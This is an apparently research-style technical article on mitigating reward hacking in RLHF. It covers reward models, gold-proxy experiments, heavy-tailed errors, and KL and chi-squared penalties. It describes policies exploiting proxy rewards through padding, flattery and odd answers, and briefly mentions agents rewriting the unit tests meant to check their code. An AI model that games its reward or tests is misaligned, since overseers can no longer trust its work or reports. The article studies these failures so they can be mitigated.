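# Methods for mitigating reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback

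## How a learned reward model gets exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models to write responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of responses, use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives responses a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model only approximates what people want, so enough training to raise the score tends to produce responses that score well but are bad, for example because they are padded or repeat what the user already believes. In this failure, called reward hacking or over-optimization, the score rises while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

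Some remedies keep the language model near responses that the reward model scores correctly. Others replace the single score per response with feedback on parts of the response. Judging either kind requires understanding how the reward model produces its score and how that score can fail.

### From preference pairs to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline. It begins with a language model that developers have fine-tuned on example responses written by people, and then has three steps.

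The first step is to collect preference pairs. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, not whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the greater length or the courteous caveat.

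The second step is to fit the reward model, usually a pretrained language model whose output layer developers replace with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

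Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of the negative log-probability of the choices that annotators actually made:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. The loss also constrains $r$ only through the responses in the dataset, so the score for any other kind of response depends on how the network extrapolates.

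In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which is called the policy and treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training raises the policy's average score under the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. Researchers usually measure this movement in nats, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the policy writes, they divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's responses.

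### One score for many choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Each token is a choice made given the prompt and everything written so far. The reward model scores only the finished text, so the reward is zero at every token but the last, which receives the whole score. Liu and colleagues treat the entire response as a single action. This is enough for the statistics of preference learning, but it hides the problem of credit assignment, where an optimiser must work out which of several hundred tokens earned the score.

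The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and it handles credit assignment with two quantities. The value function estimates, for a partial response, the expected sum of the rewards still to come if the current policy finishes it. The advantage of a token is the amount by which the expected sum after choosing that token exceeds the value just before it. PPO samples a batch of responses, scores them, estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each token, and then changes the policy so as to maximise

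$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho_t$ in the favoured direction by more than $\varepsilon$, commonly 0.2, in one update. This limits the single update and not the journey. After thousands of updates the policy can be a long way from where it began, writing text unlike anything in the preference data.

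### The gold and proxy experiment

Measuring how far a reward model's score diverges from true quality takes many human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids that expense by using another reward model in place of human labelers, and most later studies copy this design.

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project in RLHF, and treated its score as the true reward, or gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. The score from one of these smaller models is the proxy reward. They optimised a policy against the proxy reward and tracked the gold reward of its responses,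 but never used the gold reward for training. They deliberately made the gold model larger than the proxies. Human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, and a much larger gold model imitates that gap, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains.

Gao and colleagues applied pressure in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without any KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no training of the policy: it writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. For best-of-$n$ the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so even a choice among 1,000 responses travels only about 6 nats. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward, counted from the starting policy, followed these curves:

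$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gain, and $\beta$ controls how soon the curve bends down. The gold reward peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. It then falls, returning to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, roughly linearly with $d$.

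Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error to fit their data. The one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula is better supported, because they settled on its form with data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the effect with the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 sampling returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, with a high proxy score of 0.95 and a high gold score of 0.55. Gao and colleagues point out that single prompts do not follow the curve, which appears only in averages. The gold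 model is also a reward model, not a human, and it scored the pothole sentence above "A sponge", so gold scores are evidence of true quality only to the extent that the gold model is accurate.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With policy and data held fixed, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while for reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not raise it. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, and they tested only two policy sizes.

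### What later work confirmed and changed

The same curve, including the decline, appears without PPO or an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, the study found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence.

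Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that with $M$ comparisons and a distance budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Suppose the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, perhaps only some of which suit a given prompt, and carries no information about any others. The gain the data can support therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log M}$. A policy that moves $K$ nats can also gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The lower limit applies, so the practical advice is to let the distance budget grow with $\log M$ and no faster.

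If this is right, adding data helps only slowly, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about a quarter. To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. But plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence that gains flatten as data grows. They also used only best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimum of reinforcement learning, and did not train a policy with PPO or collect human judgments.

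When the policy moves outside the reward model's training data, one remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that if $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$, so each further round adds less than the one before. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this approach with four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold reward dropped below zero once the policy had moved past roughly 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances. Improvement levelled off after three rounds, consistent with the logarithm in the formula, and some over-optimization remained in every variant they tried. The two choices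 that mattered most were training each new reward model on all the preferences so far and restarting the policy from the reference model. Policies that continued from an over-optimized predecessor often failed to recover.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) tested reward models that are language models. These judges read two stories and write a verdict, either immediately or after reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet when the judges supplied preferences for training, those that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% agreement, also worked better for training policies than a later one with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues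 had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. Developers who choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs rely on a similar assumption, which looks unsafe in these results.

Reasoning may not be the cause of the reversal, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. Only five of the eight gaps had confidence intervals that excluded zero. A different learned judge compared 80 pairs of outputs and preferred the answer-at-once policies 42 times, too even a split to settle the question. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the higher-rated policy opened with the same line, which few fiction readers would consider a sign of quality. The results do seem to support the narrower claim that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not determine how well it trains a policy. Raychev and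 colleagues' findings on size broadly agree with the earlier work, and they also found that using a judge larger than the policy it trains can help.

### Three failures that look alike

Poor responses at the end of an RLHF run can have at least three different causes, and researchers do not always distinguish between them.

Extrapolation error is reward-model error on responses unlike its training data. The tornado may be an example, since a 12-million-parameter model had little basis for scoring strange answers to a riddle, and a search through 100 responses found one that it overrated. Gao and colleagues argue that random noise alone cannot explain overoptimization. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise. Gold reward would then rise more slowly than proxy reward, by half a point for each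 point if the variances were equal, but it would never fall as the measured curves do. Gao and colleagues interpret the downturn as mainly the result of responses leaving the reward model's training distribution, though they did not measure this. Wolf and colleagues have since added some support by finding that the mismatch between the proxy's and the gold model's score distributions first shrank, then grew again once the policy had moved past the kind of responses in the preference data.

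In-distribution error is reward-model error on responses that resemble the training data. If annotators often prefer longer answers, the reward model will credit length even in ordinary responses, such as the Ramaphosa answer, which was both right and long. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace this bias to raters who find complex answers hard to check and take length as a sign of thoroughness. They cite Singhal and colleagues, who found that optimizing for length accounts for a large part of the gains in standard RLHF. Reward models can learn to credit flattery in a similar way, since raters may favour responses that affirm their own views. More labels from the same raters will not remove such errors, because the labels contain them. The gold and proxy experiment may not reveal them either, because a gold model trained on human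 preferences can share the length bias, and padding then raises both scores. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people really intend as the main limitation of their work.

A single feature, such as length, can produce both in-distribution and extrapolation errors, which is one reason people confuse them. A reward model makes an in-distribution error when it credits length in comparing two answers of normal length, and an extrapolation error when it scores an answer ten times longer than any in its training data higher still.

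The remaining failure, poor learning from a sparse signal, is distinct from reward hacking and would persist even with a perfect reward model. The policy receives one reward after several hundred token choices, and the value function must learn from the same late rewards, so the advantages that PPO computes are noisy. Training discourages good phrases that appeared in a bad response and reinforces bad phrases that appeared in a good one. Training curves help distinguish the two problems. In reward hacking, the proxy reward climbs while the gold reward stalls or falls. With a sparse signal, the proxy reward itself climbs slowly or erratically because the policy has trouble maximising any reward.

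### Constraint and densification

The reliable region is the set of prompts and responses on which the proxy reward ranks outputs about as well as it does on held-out preference data. Constraint methods keep the policy inside this region or push it back when it leaves. They may penalise distance from the reference model, or lower the score where there are signs that it is unreliable. These methods target extrapolation error. They do little against in-distribution error, because the overrated long answer is well inside the reliable region, and the same raters labelled the held-out data, so it does not reveal the error. The finding of Raychev and colleagues also matters for constraint methods, because accuracy on held-out pairs does not show how far the reliable region extends.

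A densification method gives reward during a response instead of only at its end. The main distinction among these methods is whether they change the return, the sum of all rewards collected over one response. Redistribution spreads the existing score over the tokens, so each response's return stays the same. Added signal changes the return by bringing in new judgements about parts of the response. The best-known example of added signal is the process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning.

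Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to a four-sentence response whose third sentence is false. Ordinary RLHF assigns the sentences rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.9. Redistribution might assign 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which still sum to 0.9. A truthful response that scores 0.7 therefore loses to this one both before and after redistribution. Redistribution makes the signal less sparse, which changes how quickly the policy can learn which sentences affect the score, but it leaves the reward model's errors in place. Faster learning on a flawed proxy may even make true quality decline sooner. If a separate judge also checks each sentence and deducts 0.6 for the false one, the return falls to 0.3 and the truthful response wins. Added signal can thus reduce in-distribution error, provided the judge captures information that the original score did not. If the judge is itself a learned model, the policy has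 a second proxy to exploit.

All of this concerns rewards learned from preferences or similar judgements. These methods do not address the different problem of an agent that games a rule-based grader or rewrites the unit tests meant to check its code.

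## KL and chi-squared penalties on distance from the reference model

The most common constraint method leaves the reward model unchanged and penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. It assumes that the reward model can accurately score any response the reference model might plausibly have written. Whether the method works depends on how fast the penalty grows with distance and whether the reference model is the right model to stay close to.

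### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's responses. If a policy drops responses that make up half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If a policy always gives one response to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

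The penalised objective subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of this divergence from the average proxy reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Its optimum has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

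Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. If this expression replaces the reward in $J$, the reference probabilities cancel and what remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy and the divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

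The optimum therefore shifts the reference probabilities towards high-scoring responses, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the shift stronger. If one response scores $\Delta$ higher than another, the optimum multiplies its relative odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. In the riddle of the previous section, a small proxy gave the tornado 0.90 and "A sponge" 0.23. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum makes the tornado 3.8 times as likely, relative to the sponge, as it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 800. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy settles on the highest-scoring response that the reference model can write. A very large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, but no value of $\beta$ corrects the error in the scores.

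### The penalty token by token

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so in practice training software estimates the divergence from the responses that the policy actually wrote. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

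The software runs the reference model over the finished response to get its probability for each token. It then gives each token a reward of $-\beta$ times that token's log-ratio, and adds the reward model's score at the last token. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, the log-ratio is 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the token receives −0.035. A token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 receives +0.035. Single tokens can receive a positive reward from this term, but its average over the policy's responses is never positive. Although the term applies to every token, it does not indicate which tokens contributed to the reward model's score, so it does not help with credit assignment.

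### The penalty compared with early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\beta$ in their experiment with gold and proxy rewards. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same for every $\beta$. A heavier penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier on the same curve. Training without a penalty and stopping at the distance where it leveled off would have worked equally well. Because the penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they set it to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs.

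The closed form makes this result less surprising. Lowering $\beta$ moves the optimum along a single path of policies, each weighting the same scores more heavily, and an unpenalised run may follow much the same path. A penalty is still convenient because it makes the run settle instead of continuing along the path. But the developer has to choose $\beta$ without seeing the gold reward, which is as hard as choosing when to stop an unpenalised run.

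Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's own limit on each update also slows drift from the starting policy, and that it seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty. They did not know why.

A tight limit on distance can make some biases worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that policies with a small KL budget extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, as did policies with few parameters. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but over-optimization remained and may have become worse. A policy can exploit length on a small KL budget because somewhat longer answers can keep the KL divergence from the reference model low.

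### Heavy-tailed errors

The early-stopping result leaves open whether a sufficiently strict penalty is at least safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it is not when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. $U$ is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if $e^{at}\,P(U>t)\to\infty$ as $t\to\infty$ for every $a>0$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike normal and exponential distributions.

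If the proxy reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the reference model is below $\varepsilon$.

The proof constructs such a policy. Take all responses that score above some threshold $t$, raise their total probability to $g/t$, and scale down the rest. Each of these responses scores at least $t$, so for large $t$ the average reward rises by about $g$ or more. The divergence is roughly

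$$\frac{g}{t}\,\log\frac{g/t}{P(U>t)} \;\le\; \frac{g}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$$

If $U$ has a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(U>t))$ grows more slowly than any positive multiple of $t$, so the KL penalty approaches zero as $t$ increases, while the gain stays at least $g$.

With a gain of $g = 10$, a tail of $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$ and a threshold of 1,000, the policy writes extreme responses 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, it writes them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats for at least the same gain. With an exponential tail, $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats at either threshold.

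Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward $V$ is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference model's average as the divergence approaches zero. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the model it started from, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues think that with heavy-tailed errors this would probably also leave the true reward about where it began, though they support this with a toy model, not a proof.

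They also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ falls. This result can fail without independence. For example, let $V$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let $X$ be normal noise with mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error $X$ has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet as selection for high $U$ gets stricter, nearly all the selected responses have mediocre true reward and large positive errors, and the true reward stops improving.

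To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They ran both models on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and ran Starling on another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

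Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. At the same KL divergence, best-of-$n$ sampling could choose among about 1.7 million ordinary responses. This result is consistent with light-tailed scores, although a stronger search might find a worse sequence and both models are small. Light-tailed scores also make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them.

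The heavy-tail theorem therefore looks more like a warning about future reward functions than an explanation of the failures in the gold and proxy experiment. A developer can rule out the problem by bounding the reward, but a bounded reward no longer distinguishes large stakes from very large ones, which would matter for an agent that trades stocks. Kwa and colleagues attribute the declines that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and true reward, which fits Gao and colleagues' argument about independent noise. Since errors probably depend on the true reward, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

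### The reference model and the reward model's data

A KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference model, but the reward model's extrapolation error depends on the policy's distance from the reward model's training data. The two distances coincide if the reference model generated the responses that annotators compared. The theory in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) assumes this for both responses in every preference pair.

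Preference datasets do not always meet that assumption. In the PRISM example of the previous section, two different models answered the question about the South African president. If the data contain many answers from a stronger model, the reward model may score such answers accurately, yet the penalty discourages the policy from writing them because the reference model rarely does. Conversely, the penalty does not discourage responses that are common under the reference model but missing from the preference data, even though the reward model's scores for them are unreliable.

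Repeated rounds of RLHF widen the mismatch between the reference model and the responses the reward model can score reliably. When developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses, as Wolf and colleagues did, the reward model becomes more reliable on similar responses, but the original reference model stays the same. Developers can replace the reference model with a recent policy, but the penalty still measures distance from a model rather than from the reward model's data. Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) addresses the problem more directly by estimating which responses those data support.

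The log-ratio also reflects differences that barely affect a reward model's score. A policy that writes "don't" where the reference model is more likely to write "do not" is penalized every time. Averaging the log-ratio can also hide rare, extreme responses, which another penalty in the same family can address.

### Charging for the ratio instead of its logarithm

The chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself:

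$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right] = \sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a policy copies the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise writes one bizarre response, to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million. The policy is about 10,000 times as likely as the reference model to write that response. The KL divergence uses the logarithm of this ratio and is only about 0.08 nats, which is almost negligible. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself and is about 100. As the log-ratio grows, the KL penalty rises linearly and the chi-squared penalty exponentially.

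A harsher penalty also discourages good responses that happen to be unusual, so it is not necessarily better. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a reason to prefer the chi-squared penalty. It defines reward hacking as training on the proxy that leaves a policy's true reward below that of the reference model, and it shows that a condition that rules this out includes a chi-squared term.

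They assume only that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation $c$ over the reference model's responses. On other responses, the two may be related in any way or not at all.

Standardise both rewards by subtracting their means and dividing by their standard deviations, computed over the reference model's responses. Let $P$ be the standardised proxy reward and $T$ the standardised true reward. Then write

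$$P = c\,T + N$$

where the noise $N$ is whatever the true reward leaves unexplained. Under the reference model, $N$ has a mean of zero. Its covariance with $T$ is $c - c = 0$, and its variance is $1 + c^2 - 2c^2 = 1 - c^2$. Averaging over the responses of some other policy $\pi$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] = \frac{1}{c}\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[N]\big)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference model, in standard deviations. Training reveals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]$, the gain in proxy reward. The danger lies in $\mathbb{E}_\pi[N]$, which is the part of the proxy gain that comes from exploiting errors. Since $N$ averages zero under the reference model, subtracting that average changes nothing, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the result:

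$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] = \sum_y \sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,N\cdot\frac{\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,N^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_y\frac{(\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}} \;=\; \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}$$

Putting the pieces together,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\Big)$$

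A positive right-hand side guarantees that the policy beats the reference model on true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so the penalty is smaller when the proxy is more accurate.

### How much the bound guarantees

Suppose $c = 0.8$, so that $\sqrt{1-c^2} = 0.6$, and suppose the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. If a policy writes only the higher-scoring half of the reference model's responses, it doubles their probability, so $\chi^2 = 1$. Its average proxy reward rises by 0.80 standard deviations. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least $(0.80 - 0.60)/0.8 = 0.25$ standard deviations.

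If the policy now keeps only the top tenth, its KL divergence from the reference model is just 2.3 nats, but $\chi^2 = 9$. The proxy gain is 1.755 and the subtracted term is $0.6\times 3 = 1.8$, so the bound falls just below zero. The correlation therefore no longer guarantees an improvement, though the true reward has not necessarily fallen.

The bound weakens quickly as the KL divergence grows. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $\chi^2$ is always at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}-1$. At 10 nats, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is at least 148, and with $c=0.8$ the proxy reward would have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed anything. Wolf and colleagues' PPO runs passed 200 nats. The bound does not guarantee safety at such distances, and its practical use is to suggest how a penalty should grow.

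Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They construct cases where some policy improves on the reference model in both proxy and true reward, but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

Estimates of the correlation $c$ can also be misleading. In principle, $c$ accounts for in-distribution error, because a proxy that favors length correlates less with true quality, which raises the recommended penalty. But developers can only estimate $c$ from human labels, and raters who like long answers will make the proxy look more accurate than it is.

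### Experiments and occupancy measures

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in RLHF and in four simulated environments outside language: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small gridworld. A KL penalty usually compares action distributions, the probabilities of each action in a given state, but in the simulated environments it could instead compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the states and actions it encounters over time, with later ones discounted.

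In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes almost identical actions, but the small reductions accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. This drift increases a penalty on occupancy measures but barely affects a penalty on action distributions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad class of divergences between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

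Occupancy measures are harder to compute because there is no formula for the probability that a policy reaches a given glucose level. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. The algorithm exponentiates this output, multiplies it by $\lambda/\sqrt{\chi^2}$, subtracts the result from the reward, and updates the policy with PPO.

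The two divergences are equal for a language model that writes one response to one prompt, because the prompt is the only state and the response is the only action. The KL divergences remain equal even if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the divergences to differ once training covers long conversations or tool use, where replies from users and programs also determine what happens next.

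The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds in three of the environments, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. The occupancy rows use states and actions together. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
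| KL, action distributions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, action distributions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy measures | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as above |
| Chi-squared, occupancy measures | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as above |
| True reward, no proxy | −0.93 | −43.4 | not run |

Penalizing distance between occupancy measures instead of action distributions makes a large difference in the insulin simulator, where the penalties on action distributions failed to improve on the reference policy. The choice between KL and chi-squared matters less. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty gave the best result.

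For RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using a larger reward model as the true reward. They did not train a policy on this reward because they found that, with enough optimisation, the policy could hack the larger model too. The median result was 0.13 higher with chi-squared than with KL. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared, so the difference in medians is weak evidence for chi-squared, and its greater stability is somewhat stronger evidence. Both penalties easily beat the unpenalised run, but that run had already collapsed, so the comparison does not show that either penalty would beat stopping at the right moment. Laidlaw and colleagues also selected the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer could not do. However, chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which helps when the best one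 is unknown.

The chi-squared penalty is hard to estimate for long responses. The ratio for a whole response is the exponential of its summed per-token log-ratios, so a single response with a total log-ratio of 30 contributes about $10^{13}$ to the estimate. A few samples can therefore dominate the estimate for a batch.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build a chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimization. DPO relies on the closed form of the KL optimum. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two scores matters, so that term cancels, and the policy can be fitted to preference pairs directly by minimising

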